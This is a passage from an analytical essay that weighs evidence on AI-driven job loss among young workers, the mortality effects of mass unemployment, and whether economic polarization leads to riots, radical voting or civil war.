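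The study's main weakness is that occupations exposed to AI differ from others in more than exposure. They employ more graduates, for example, so anything that harmed young graduates' prospects could look like an effect of AI. In a sample going back to 2018, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap halves to 9 points. The smaller figure is the better estimate if graduates suffered for some separate reason, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, but the larger one is better if an occupation's share of graduates mainly reflects how much of its work AI can do.

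ADP's clients also include a larger share of large firms and a smaller share of shops and restaurants than the country as a whole. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared their figures with the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the Census Bureau. The table shows young people's employment growth from 2022 to 2024 in the most exposed fifth of occupations minus their employment growth in the least exposed fifth, in percentage points.

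| Industry | ADP payrolls | Census survey |
|---|---|---|
| All industries | −13.2 | −2.2 |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 | −21.3 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 |

The ADP payroll data and the Census Bureau survey show similar results for banks, law firms and software companies, but different results for schools, hospitals and government offices, partly because the Bureau changed how it weights its survey. For the economy as a whole, the gap in the survey is too small to distinguish from zero. Some young people may have found AI-exposed jobs at employers that ADP covers poorly, in which case the payroll figures overstate the national decline.

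### Slower hiring, few extra layoffs

In the ADP records, young people in exposed occupations do not leave or lose their jobs more often than before. Employers have instead hired fewer of them. This can raise unemployment even if nobody loses a job who would have kept it before. If a fraction s of workers leave or lose their jobs each month, and a fraction f of unemployed people find one, the unemployment rate settles at

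u = s ÷ (s + f)

The job-finding rate of unemployed Americans has fallen from 30 to 25 per cent since early 2023, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Job-Finding Anomalies of the Current Expansion* (2026). With a job-separation rate of 1 per cent, a fall of that size would raise unemployment from 3.2 to 3.8 per cent. This calculation ignores people who enter or leave the labour force.

In *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (2026), Kaymak, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, finds that unemployment has risen more since late 2022 in occupations whose tasks AI can do, especially among the young. People in these occupations are taking longer to find new jobs, but they are not losing or leaving jobs at a faster rate. This does not prove that AI caused the rise, since anything else that reduced demand for the same occupations would have a similar effect.

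Hiring has also slowed outside the occupations most exposed to AI. *Aggregate or Structural?* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026) groups American workers by how steadily they have worked and how exposed their occupations are to AI, then measures how much each group contributed to the fall since mid-2023 in the rate at which people leave unemployment. The rate fell most for people with steady work histories in exposed occupations. But this group is a small part of the unemployed and accounts for at most about a third of the total fall, while people in less exposed occupations account for about half. The exposure scores date from 2020, before ChatGPT, and may misclassify some occupations.

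Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research by Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues as suggestive evidence that layoffs have also risen among Californian graduates in exposed jobs. The group's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026) follows AI-related job loss through unemployment insurance claims.

In a November 2026 report, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, estimate that America has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if pre-pandemic growth had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs, according to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

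The estimated shortfall of 1.5 million jobs depends heavily on the baseline. The report extends the 2005–2019 trend, which gives about 33.4 million white-collar jobs, and compares this with the actual 31.9 million. A slowdown in growth of about two-thirds of a percentage point a year after 2019, for reasons unrelated to AI, would account for the whole shortfall. The drop of 700,000 is more reliable because it does not depend on the trend, although it too could have several causes.

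If employers were shutting out beginners on a large scale, new graduates should have struggled to find work in the summer of 2026. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the Current Population Survey, the household survey behind the official unemployment rate, to study people aged 22 to 25 who had left education with a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification. Unemployment in this group always jumps in June, so they compared June to August 2026 with the same months of the previous four years. They also compared the group with older graduates and with young people without degrees.

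None of these comparisons showed a significant rise in the graduates' unemployment rate. Counting people who want a job but have not recently looked for one raises the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either. However, the survey includes few of these graduates, so it could miss a moderate increase. If AI had already harmed graduates in 2023 or 2024, the comparison with earlier summers would also understate the harm.

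Fairlie and Wu's result is compatible with the decline in the ADP payrolls, because a graduate who hoped to become an analyst and now works in a café counts as employed. In the ADP sample, growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the losses in exposed ones, and total employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by only 1.9 per cent. Young people may be finding work, but less often in the occupations that train future professionals.

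### Firms that use AI and firms that do not

Comparisons between occupations don't show whether the firms hiring fewer beginners are the ones using AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) could check this in Denmark for *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers and teachers, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024. They compared workers who took up AI chatbots with similar workers who did not, before and after ChatGPT's release.

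The average effect of chatbots on earnings and hours was close to zero, and the estimates are precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2 per cent. Employment of young workers in exposed occupations has also declined in Denmark, but workplaces that encourage chatbot use have not cut jobs or the hiring of young people more than other workplaces have.

About 40 per cent of workers had tried the chatbots at work even where employers did nothing to promote them. Where employers encouraged their use and supplied both tools and training, 93 per cent had tried them, 28 per cent used them daily and 19 per cent reported saving more than an hour a day. Most users spent the time they saved on other tasks. Earnings of users who moved to new occupations grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers', but too few moved to affect the average.

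This is the best evidence that AI was not the main reason for the decline in young people's jobs up to the end of 2024. But the records stop before much more capable AI systems arrived, and the method can miss effects that spread from one firm to another. For example, if an accountancy firm with AI takes clients from one without it, the second firm may stop hiring. Firms may also hire less because they expect to adopt AI later. In both cases, the method would count the drop in hiring as a trend at firms without AI.

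### Why the studies disagree

Some researchers measure a job's exposure to AI by estimating what AI could do in it, and others by counting what people use AI for. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, compares five measures and finds that they give similar results for janitors but different results for more exposed occupations. It also cites a survey by Alexander Bick and colleagues in which existing measures explained only about half of the differences in AI use between workers. But the choice of measure does not explain every disagreement. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis with five other measures, and in each case young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 10 to 13 per cent.

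The studies also cover different years and outcomes. A note from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) contrasts two American papers. Johnston and Makridis, with data up to 2024, find that employment rose more in sectors more exposed to AI. Tucker finds that exposed industries hired fewer early-career workers immediately after ChatGPT's release, although some of this trend may have begun earlier. These findings can both be true, because a sector can increase total employment while hiring fewer early-career workers.

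The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two by timing alone. Higher rates discourage firms from expanding, but they hit construction especially hard, and construction jobs are among the least exposed to AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, their 18-point gap hardly changes, and it kept widening long after rates peaked. However, their measure of sensitivity mostly reflects how rates affected goods-producing industries before 2020, so it may understate the effect on software firms and other office employers.

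The pandemic is another possible cause, because firms hired many office workers in 2020 and 2021 and later cut back. In the ADP sample, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth between 2018–19 and mid-2020, and has since fallen about 30 points. The first 13 points of the fall reversed the earlier rise and were complete by November 2022. Something else must explain the remaining 17 points, and AI is only one possibility. Another is remote work, which may make employers less willing to train beginners. Other researchers have found that allowing for remote work greatly weakens the link between AI exposure and junior hiring, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not reproduce that result in their own data. Fairlie and Wu found some sign that young graduates' unemployment in 2026 was related to how easily people can do an occupation's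 work from home.

### Polarization, a narrowing from the top or exclusion of the young

Few of these studies sort jobs by pay, as Goos and Manning did to detect polarization in Britain. Exposure to AI is a poor substitute for pay, because highly exposed occupations include both well-paid software developers and lower-paid bank tellers, receptionists and book-keeping clerks. AI may be prolonging an earlier fall in demand for clerical workers while starting to reduce demand for better-paid ones, and a single average for exposed jobs cannot separate the two effects.

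Some evidence suggests that the gap between graduates and other workers is narrowing because graduates' prospects are worsening. The white-collar economy is shrinking while the rest grows. According to the San Francisco Fed, the job-finding rate of unemployed graduates fell by 30 per cent between January 2023 and January 2026. It fell by 18 per cent for people with some college education and rose for those who had not finished high school. In the recession of 2007–09, by contrast, it fell at every level of education. The Minneapolis Fed's *Are Americans still looking?* (2026) reports that graduates are still less likely than others to be out of work for six months or more, but that their advantage is shrinking.

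However, experienced people in jobs exposed to AI have kept them, and less educated Americans have not clearly gained. Among people who were not looking for work, the rate of moving into a job fell by about a fifth for those with no college education but did not fall for graduates.

Exclusion of young workers describes the ADP data well, but it does not explain why the San Francisco Fed found an especially large drop in job-finding among unemployed people aged 35 to 54. Taken together, the results best fit a division between people who already have a professional or office job and people who are trying to get one. Young people are more often in the second group because they have had less time to find such a job, and experienced workers who lose their jobs join them.

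If AI were dividing workers by income, pay should eventually diverge as well. So far, Brynjolfsson and colleagues find little difference in base pay trends between occupations more and less exposed to AI. Their figures omit bonuses and share awards, which matter most in well-paid jobs. Wages may also adjust slowly, since employers rarely cut them.

Few studies estimate how AI's effect on pay varies with wage level, and their results conflict. Edlich and Slok report that real wages in highly exposed occupations have fallen 6.7 per cent behind since 2023. They put the loss at 10.7 per cent in the lowest-paid quarter of occupations and 24.3 per cent for service workers, with no significant effect on top earners. If this is right, AI is already widening the gap between the top and the bottom. But Edlich and Slok work for an investment firm, and a loss of nearly a quarter within about two years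 would be extraordinary given that the Danish records rule out average effects above 2 per cent. The Danish survey covers few low-paid service jobs and ADP covers restaurants and shops poorly, so neither settles the question for the lowest-paid.

*AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity* (Pinheiro, 2026) fits a model of the whole American economy to data. In the model, AI complements highly skilled workers and their equipment, so cheaper AI would tend to raise their pay relative to other people's. The estimate treats skilled workers as one group, so it would not detect a split between experienced professionals and graduates looking for a first job. Pinheiro also finds that AI still plays only a small part in production.

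Studies of jobs and wages also leave out the gap between workers and owners of capital. In Korinek and colleagues' middle scenario, income from capital grows far more than income from work, while pay in cognitive occupations barely falls. Economic polarization could therefore advance a long way even if payroll data were not much more alarming than in 2026.

### Slow effects and stronger AI

The evidence so far suggests that adopting AI does not immediately cause large job losses. By late 2024, most Danish employers in exposed occupations had adopted chatbots, but pay and hours had hardly changed. Firms need time to reorganize, and workers still have much to do when only some of their tasks are automated. McCrory notes that Claude does not handle all the tasks of any single occupation in the US government's database, so people are still needed to direct it and catch its errors.

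This reason for calm would disappear if AI learned to do the remaining tasks, and the change could be as sudden as the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model. A calm 2026 is therefore only weak evidence against mass displacement later. Consider someone who gave mass displacement by 2035 a 30 per cent chance. Suppose this person thought a calm 2026 was 70 per cent likely if mass displacement was coming and 95 per cent likely if it was not. After seeing the calm, the estimate should fall to

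(0.3 × 0.7) ÷ (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.95) = 0.24

or 24 per cent. Someone who had expected mass layoffs by 2026 should revise much further.

Slow hiring could gradually shrink an occupation by a large amount, even with few layoffs. If employers dismiss nobody, but 15 per cent of the people in an occupation leave each year and none are replaced, the occupation halves in a little over four years.

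## Whether mass unemployment would cause mass deaths

If AI eventually put a large part of the workforce out of work, the job losses themselves might kill people. Arguments for the breakdown route often begin with this claim, and *Labor Participation is an Alignment Risk* relies on it heavily. Foster writes that each extra percentage point of unemployment raises mortality by about 2 per cent, which in the United States means at least 40,000 more deaths a year for the next two to five years. If worldwide unemployment stayed above 30 per cent for more than a few years, Foster adds, more than 100 million people could die.

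The larger figure follows from the smaller one if the same ratio holds everywhere. About 60 million people die each year, and world unemployment is about 5 per cent. If unemployment rose to 30 per cent, and each of the 25 additional points raised deaths by 2 per cent, there would be 30 million more deaths a year, an increase of half. The additional deaths would pass 100 million in the fourth year. The claim therefore depends almost entirely on the assumption that each point raises deaths by 2 per cent.

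### Brenner's estimate

Foster takes the ratio from Harvey Brenner, who presented it to a committee of the US Congress in 1979. He compared yearly unemployment and death rates for a whole country over several decades. He allowed for a delay between losing work and dying, which is reasonable because stress, drinking and heart disease can take years to kill.

Because this method relies on a single country's history, it cannot easily separate the effect of unemployment from the effects of other changes at the time. Much of Brenner's research covers the four decades from the 1930s. The biggest change in unemployment over that period was its steep fall after the Great Depression, as Ruhm (2004) points out in *Macroeconomic Conditions, Health and Mortality*. Antibiotics and better nutrition reduced mortality in the same decades, so unemployment and deaths would have fallen together even if neither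 affected the other. Critics also objected to how Brenner chose the length of the delay. A researcher who tries many delays will probably find one at which two unrelated series seem to move together.

Most later research did not corroborate Brenner, although Foster writes that it largely did. Wagstaff (1985) surveyed the critiques and attempted replications in *Time series analysis of the relationship between unemployment and mortality* and concluded that Brenner's analyses were not convincing evidence. Ruhm lists three further studies that corrected the problems and failed to reproduce the results.

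### Death rates in recessions

Economists now usually compare places within a country. Ruhm (1996), in *Are Recessions Good For Your Health?*, a paper that appeared in its final form in 2000, applied this approach to American states. In simplified form, the model is

death rate = state effect + year effect + γ × unemployment rate

The state effect covers lasting differences between states, such as the different lifestyles of Nevada and Utah. The year effect covers anything that affects every state at once, such as a new drug. The coefficient γ then measures whether deaths rise or fall in a state when its unemployment rises more than in other states.

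Ruhm found that deaths fell when the economy weakened. Nine of the ten causes of death in the paper became less common, and suicide was the important exception. In later studies of this kind, total mortality typically falls by 0.3 to 0.5 per cent for each percentage-point rise in unemployment. People drive less in a downturn, and tend to smoke less and exercise more. Cancer deaths hardly change, which makes the result more credible, because cancer develops too slowly to respond to a recession. *The long-term effect of the Great Recession on European mortality* lists similar findings for Germany, Spain, Norway and Japan, but not for France.

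In *Lives vs. Livelihoods*, Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and colleagues (2024) compared death rates across 741 local labour markets in the United States where unemployment rose by different amounts during the recession of 2007–09. The age-adjusted death rate fell by 0.5 per cent for each extra percentage point of unemployment. National unemployment rose by 4.6 points, which implies 2.3 per cent fewer deaths a year. The reduction lasted at least ten years, although the later estimates are imprecise. Of more than 300 experts they asked to predict the result, half expected deaths to rise and 27 per cent expected a fall.

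Finkelstein and colleagues estimate that lower air pollution explains at least a fifth of the fall in deaths, and possibly all of it. About three-quarters of the averted deaths were among people aged 65 or over, few of whom had jobs. However, a comparison between places cannot detect harm that affects the whole country equally, such as distress over a stock-market crash.

The Great Depression is a better test of a large shock because American unemployment reached 23 per cent, according to Scientific American's *When the Economy Is in the Red*. In *Life and death during the Great Depression*, Tapia Granados and Diez Roux found that mortality fell between 1930 and 1933 and tended to peak in boom years such as 1929 and 1937. Life expectancy rose from 57.1 years in 1929 to 63.3 in 1932, according to the University of Michigan's 2009 announcement of the study. Suicides increased, but they made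 up less than 2 per cent of deaths.

Other researchers doubt that the Depression improved life expectancy. *Great depression did not significantly improve life expectancy in the USA*, an announcement from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, describes a study of 30 causes of death in 114 cities between 1929 and 1937. The study found no clear link between the Depression and most of the changes in mortality. The two teams disagree about whether the Depression saved lives, but neither found that it killed people on a large scale.

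Evidence from outside the United States is less reassuring. *Economic Conditions and Mortality* (Cutler, Huang and Lleras-Muney, 2016) used up to 200 years of data from 32 countries and found that small recessions go with lower mortality but large ones with higher mortality. However, *Health Effects of Economic Crises* (Ruhm, 2016) found that severe national recessions in the United States reduced deaths about twice as much as the unemployment rate alone would predict. Poverty may explain the difference, since for much of those 200 years a deep slump could leave people hungry. *The public health impact of economic fluctuations in a Latin American country* found that downturns in Colombia between 1980 and 2010 did not reduce deaths, and that deaths rose in some periods and age groups.

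### The people who lose their jobs

A recession can lower a country's overall death rate while raising the death rate among people who lose their jobs. Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, followed men in Pennsylvania who had worked for the same employer from 1974 to 1979. They compared men who left in the early and mid-1980s, when their firms were shedding at least 30 per cent of their staff, with similar men who had not lost their jobs this way. In the year after the job loss, the displaced men's death rates were 50 to 100 per cent higher than expected. Twenty years later they were still 10 to 15 per cent higher. If that increase lasted, a man who lost his job at 40 would lose 1.0 to 1.5 years of life expectancy.

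Sick men might be more likely to lose their jobs, which would produce the same pattern even if unemployment did no harm. To check this, Sullivan and von Wachter also compared whole firms, counting the men who stayed as well as those who left, and the results were consistent with the first comparison. The effect may be smaller elsewhere, because Pennsylvania's recession was severe. Similar studies found higher mortality after job loss in Sweden but not in Finland.

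Job loss can cause deaths even while overall mortality falls. If unemployment rises by one percentage point and everyone who loses a job faces double the usual risk of death, total deaths rise by about 0.25 per cent, because people under 65 account for about a quarter of American deaths. If cleaner air and emptier roads also reduce everyone's risk by 0.75 per cent, total deaths instead fall by 0.5 per cent, which matches the estimate for 2007–09.

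The same calculation makes Brenner's ratio hard to believe. If a one-point rise in unemployment increased total deaths by 2 per cent, and all the victims had lost their jobs, people who lost their jobs would have to die at nine times the normal rate. Some victims could be relatives, or workers who fear for their own jobs, but a very large part of the increase would still be unexplained.

Not all studies find that downturns are safe for the population as a whole. Halliday, in *Are Recessions Bad for Your Health?*, followed individual Americans from 1984 to 1993 and found that a one-percentage-point rise in unemployment raised working-age men's risk of dying within the next year by 6 per cent. The study found no such effect among women or the elderly. Working-age men account for roughly 15 per cent of American deaths, so a 6 per cent increase in their deaths would raise total deaths by less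 than 1 per cent.

### A rise from 4 to 20 per cent

About three million Americans die each year. The table applies each estimate to a 16-point rise in American unemployment, from 4 to 20 per cent.

| Basis of the estimate | Change in deaths | Extra deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Brenner: +2% per point | +32% | +960,000 |
| Finkelstein and colleagues: −0.5% per point | −8% | −240,000 |
| Sullivan and von Wachter: job losers only, first year | +2% to +4% | +60,000 to +120,000 |
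| Sullivan and von Wachter: job losers only, after 20 years | +0.4% to +0.6% | +12,000 to +18,000 |

Neither Brenner nor Finkelstein and colleagues estimated their ratio for a shock this large or permanent. The first two rows differ by 1.2 million deaths a year, and only one of them shows deaths rising. The last two rows assume that job losers start with the average death rate for people under 65, and do not account for ageing.

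The second row is too optimistic for unemployment caused by AI, which would differ from a recession. In a recession, people lose their jobs because the economy is producing less, which also makes the air cleaner. If AI did the work instead, lorries and power stations would keep running, and data centres would need more electricity. Fewer people would commute, but much of the benefit that usually outweighs the deaths among job losers could disappear. The rows based on job losers are therefore the better guide, although their estimates could be too low if people never worked again.

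### Duration, income and medical care

Most of the men in Pennsylvania did work again, but their long-run earnings were 15 to 20 per cent lower. Sullivan and von Wachter calculate that this loss could account for half to three-quarters of the lasting rise in their death rate. Someone who could never work again because of AI could lose far more income. Ruhm cites American evidence that temporary income growth is associated with higher mortality and permanent growth with lower. A permanent loss of income might therefore do harm that a short recession does not.

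Deaths from suicide, drug overdose and alcoholic liver disease, which the economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton call "deaths of despair", rose in the United States from about 65,000 a year in 1995 to about 158,000 in 2018. The rise was concentrated among people without a university degree, and Case and Deaton link it to decades of worsening work and the resulting damage to families and communities. Unemployment fell to very low levels for part of this period, so the national rate would have been a poor warning sign.

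Case and Deaton's critics put more weight on the supply of opioids, since other rich countries also lost factory jobs without an overdose epidemic on this scale. Job losses and opioid supply may have worked together. Finkelstein and colleagues cite Pierce and Schott, who found that fatal overdoses among working-age people increased in American counties that lost more jobs to Chinese imports. They also cite Schwandt and von Wachter, who found that people who entered the labour market when unemployment was high had higher mortality several decades later. If AI is now making it harder for graduates to start a career, any effect on their health might not show up in death records until the 2040s or later.

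Income support seems to reduce the risk of death from unemployment. *Inequalities in US Life Expectancy by Area Unemployment Level, 1990–2010* cites a comparison in which unemployed people had 2.4 times the death rate of others in the United States but only 1.4 times in Germany. Americans without unemployment benefits were among those who fared worst. Each gap exists partly because ill people find it harder to keep a job, and the two countries differ in more than their benefits.

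Health insurance is another likely reason for the difference. Many Americans get theirs through an employer and can lose it along with the job, while Germans keep theirs. However, a monthly payment to replace lost wages might not remove all the harm. Finkelstein and colleagues cite a study by Cesarini and others in which winning a lottery had no effect on adults' mortality over the next ten years, although winning a prize is not the same as replacing a lost wage.

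Cuts in foreign aid could kill more people than unemployment in the donor countries. Foster cites a report that aid helped to save nearly 700 million lives in 25 years. That is 28 million a year, about half of all deaths worldwide, which is almost certainly too many to attribute to aid. But if aid saves a tenth as many, or 2.8 million a year, cutting it by a third for ten years would lead to about nine million deaths. AI would probably make donor countries richer overall, so they could afford to keep paying. But governments that now depend on taxing wages might fail to tax the new profits, and might cut aid before benefits at home.

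### How many people could die

A 16-point rise in unemployment across the rich countries would put about 100 million people out of work. If each lost 1.0 to 1.5 years of life, as the displaced men in Pennsylvania did, the total would be roughly 100 to 150 million years. Someone who dies at 40 loses about 40 years, so this is equivalent to 2.5 to 4 million deaths at that age, spread over several decades.

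Foster's scenario of 30 per cent unemployment worldwide would put nearly 900 million more people out of work. The same calculation gives the equivalent of 22 to 34 million deaths, which would count as a global catastrophe, though a slow one and well short of 100 million deaths. The scenario would require AI to displace vast numbers of workers in poor countries, where many people farm their own land or trade on the street. The calculation also treats every worker like a man who loses a long-held job in middle age, although Sullivan and von Wachter found that job loss had little effect on men close to retirement. But people who never worked again, or who lived in countries without benefits or hospitals, could fare worse than the Pennsylvania men in that study.

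Unemployment alone is unlikely to cause a global catastrophe, although it could cause millions of early deaths. Mass unemployment would not be an existential catastrophe either, because nearly everyone would survive and governments could reduce the harm at any time by supporting people's incomes and health care. A wider breakdown of the economy and the state is more dangerous. Russian men's life expectancy fell by about six years between 1990 and 1994, after the Soviet system collapsed, even though unemployment stayed below 10 per cent.

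## Whether economic division leads to unrest, dictatorship or war

For the breakdown route to end in catastrophe, economic division would have to start a major war or cause a failure on the scale of Russia's in the early 1990s, when men died younger while the whole economic and political system was failing. Machines that replaced workers have caused riots and moved votes towards radical parties. Slumps have helped to destroy some democracies, but others have survived them, and no economic crisis has yet caused a collapse from which the world could not recover.

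### Measuring division

Most research on inequality uses the Gini coefficient, which is half the average income gap between two randomly chosen people, divided by average income. It runs from 0, when everyone earns the same, to almost 1, when one person earns everything. In 1994 the economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray argued that social tension depends on something else, namely whether people cluster into a few large groups that are far apart. They proposed this measure of polarization:

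P = Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢ¹⁺ᵃ × sⱼ × |yᵢ − yⱼ|

Here sᵢ is group i's share of the population, yᵢ is the income of each of its members, and the sum runs over all pairs of groups. The number a, which ranges from 0 to about 1.6, sets how much group size matters. When a is 0, P is the average income gap, which equals the Gini coefficient multiplied by twice the average income. When a is larger, big groups get more weight than their share of the population. This is based on the idea that people feel hostile to those whose incomes differ from theirs, especially when many others share their own income level.

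Suppose six groups of equal size earn 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The three poorest then merge into one group that earns 2, and the three richest into one that earns 5, so average income stays at 3.5.

| | Six groups earning 1 to 6 | Two halves earning 2 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of income gaps | 70 | 6 |
| Gini coefficient | 70 × (1/6)² ÷ 7 = 0.28 | 6 × (1/2)² ÷ 7 = 0.21 |
| Polarization (a = 1) | 70 × (1/6)³ = 0.32 | 6 × (1/2)³ = 0.75 |

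Inequality falls because the gaps within each half have disappeared, but polarization more than doubles because everyone now belongs to one large group facing another. Duclos, Esteban and Ray (2004), in *Polarization*, compared real data from 21 countries and found that the two measures often rank them differently.

A split between a few owners and everyone else raises both measures. If 1 per cent of people own the machines and receive half of all income, and the rest earn equal wages, the Gini coefficient is 0.49 and P is 1.7, with average income still at 3.5. This division would therefore show up in ordinary inequality statistics. A split into two large groups, such as people with secure professional jobs and people who cannot get them, is more likely to go undetected.

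In *Revisiting the Measurement of Polarization*, Crespo and Raventós-Pujol (2025) argue that Esteban and Ray derived their polarization formula from an unnecessary assumption, and that it can rank societies in counter-intuitive ways. They propose a wider family of measures that satisfy the same basic principles.

### Income gaps and civil war

Income gaps between individuals have been a poor predictor of civil war. James Fearon and David Laitin found in a 2003 study of civil wars since 1945 that poor countries with weak governments and mountainous terrain were more prone to war, but that income inequality made no clear difference.

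*Ethnicity and Conflict* (Esteban, Mayoral and Ray, 2012) offers an explanation for why violent conflict may form along ethnic lines rather than between rich and poor. Poor people may resent the rich, but they lack the money and organization to sustain a rebellion. They would also gain little directly from winning, since a farm labourer cannot easily take over a banker's job. Members of rival ethnic groups often do the same kinds of work, so the winners can push the losers out and take their jobs. An ethnic group also includes rich people who can fund a war and poor people who can fight in it.

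In their theory, the kind of division that matters depends on what the groups are fighting for. If each group is fully cohesive, the formula reduces to

intensity of conflict ≈ λP + (1 − λ)F

where P is polarization between ethnic groups, F is the chance that two randomly chosen people belong to different groups, and λ is the share of the prize that the winners need not divide among themselves. Political power and religious dominance are prizes of this kind, and they make polarization more dangerous. Oil money is different, because a small group that seizes it has more for each member. Many small groups may therefore fight over it, which is why F matters more.

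Esteban and colleagues tested the theory on 138 countries between 1960 and 2008, in periods of about five years. They used the distance between the groups' languages in place of income gaps. Raising ethnic polarization from the 20th to the 80th percentile, with other variables at their averages, increased the probability of a conflict with at least 25 battle deaths in a year from about 13 to 29 per cent. For wars with at least 1,000 deaths in a year, the probability rose from under 3 per cent to just under 10 per cent. Adding the Gini coefficient of personal incomes to the analysis did not change the estimate for ethnic polarization.

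These results support Esteban and Ray's idea that large, distant groups are dangerous, but they do not show that a gap in pay has the same effect as a gap in language or religion. Even ethnic polarization often does not lead to violence. Sri Lanka, Estonia and Guatemala have similar ethnic diversity and are all highly polarized. The data record 26 years of conflict in Sri Lanka and 30 in Guatemala, but none in Estonia.

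Income gaps are more dangerous when they divide ethnic groups or regions. Lars-Erik Cederman and co-authors combined maps of where ethnic groups live with estimates of local wealth. They found that in highly unequal countries, groups much poorer or much richer than the national average fought more often than groups near it. A poor group may believe that others exploit it, while a rich one may want to stop paying for everyone else.

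The danger from AI would therefore depend on who lost their jobs as well as how many. Suppose one region of a country depends on call centres and another on mining, and the two speak different languages. AI that answered the calls would impoverish one language group and spare the other, and the two groups could end up fighting over control of the state. If the same number of job losses were spread evenly across regions and communities, people would have less reason to organize along ethnic lines.

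By contrast, doubling a country's income per head is associated with about 28 per cent lower odds of conflict in Esteban and colleagues' main estimate. AI that made countries richer might therefore make civil war less likely. But if rich countries are peaceful because most of their people have a lot to lose, growth that went almost entirely to the owners of AI would offer less protection.

### Threshing machines and Britain's long stagnation

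Riots need much less money and organization than civil wars, and new machines have caused them before. In England around 1800, farm labourers earned up to half of their winter income from threshing, or beating grain out of its husks. Horse-powered threshing machines made each worker about five times as productive, so farmers needed far fewer people. Between 1830 and 1832, labourers and local craftsmen responded with the Captain Swing riots, which included more than 3,000 incidents of arson, looting and machine-breaking.

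*Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) uses newspaper advertisements and farm surveys to work out which of 9,674 parishes had threshing machines. Riots broke out in 13.6 per cent of the parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1 per cent of those with at least one.

This difference could be misleading if farmers avoided buying machines in places prone to unrest, or if something else encouraged both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes by soil type. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with lighter soil had more machines and more riots in 1830–32, but had not had more riots before the machines spread. The comparison implies more than six extra riots for each recorded machine. That estimate is probably too high, because the records miss most machines and each recorded machine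 may represent several. The comparison is still good evidence that the machines helped cause the unrest.

Labourers who could find other work seem to have rioted less. In the half of parishes closer to a manufacturing town, the link between machines and riots was only about a third as strong as in the other half. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which labourers used to keep a cow or a few sheep. Workers displaced by AI could also have other work to turn to if AI raised pay for builders and electricians, as in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, but full automation would remove that option.

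The army put down the Swing riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. Twenty years earlier the government had sent 12,000 troops against the Luddites, textile workers who smashed machines in 1811–13. In *Political Machinery*, which compares early industrial Britain with the United States in the age of robots, Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) write that this was more men than Wellington took to fight Napoleon's army in the Peninsular War in 1808.

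Early industrial Britain is probably the closest historical parallel to the economic polarization that AI might cause. Frey and colleagues recount that real wages hardly rose before 1840, while the share of national income going to profits doubled and that of the top 5 per cent almost doubled. Power looms reduced hand-loom weavers to bare subsistence. Men were shorter in 1850 than in 1760, a sign of poor nutrition. The economic historian Gregory Clark dates the improvement in wages earlier, to the 1820s, but even on his account workers gained little from the new machines for decades.

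Yet Britain had no revolution. Parliament gave more men the vote in 1832 and limited children's factory hours a year later. Historians link the voting reform partly to fear of further unrest. In 1848, revolutions spread through much of Europe but not to Britain, the most industrialized country. More than half a century of division brought misery, riots and harsh repression, but the state survived and eventually shared more of the gains.

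Britain's experience offers only limited reassurance about AI. Average wages stagnated but did not collapse, and factories, mines and railways still needed millions of workers, which gave them some power to demand reform. The recovery also came too late for many people. In Northamptonshire, competition from factories destroyed the local cloth industry, and the benefits of industrialization arrived only generations later.

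### Robots, banking crises and radical votes

Citizens in a democracy can vote against incumbents instead of rioting. Frey and colleagues tested whether automation changed votes across 3,108 American counties. They estimated each area's exposure to robots from its industries in 2011 and the number of robots those industries added nationwide by 2015. Between the 2012 and 2016 elections, the Republican share of the vote rose by 1.3 percentage points more in a county at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th.

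Exposed counties also differ in education, race and industry. Adjusting for these and other differences, and comparing only counties in the same state, reduces the gap to about 0.4 points. Frey and colleagues prefer an estimate of about 0.9 points, which also uses each area's industries in 1980 to filter out recent local shocks. When they instead predicted exposure from European robot adoption, the same adjustments made the estimate too imprecise to be useful.

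They also calculated that Hillary Clinton would have beaten Donald Trump if robot use had barely grown after 2011. That result depends heavily on the election being close, since Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by less than one percentage point each. A small effect on votes can change who governs in such a close election, but it is weak evidence that automation could make a society ungovernable.

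The effect looks larger in Europe. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. Because people who lost their jobs to robots may now work in occupations that look safe, the researchers estimated each person's exposure from the job they would probably have had before robots spread, how easily machines can do that job, and how fast the country was adopting robots. People at the 75th percentile of exposure were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than people at the 25th, according to Bocconi, the researchers' university. Average support was only about 5 per cent. The link remained after they allowed for hostility to immigration and other common explanations.

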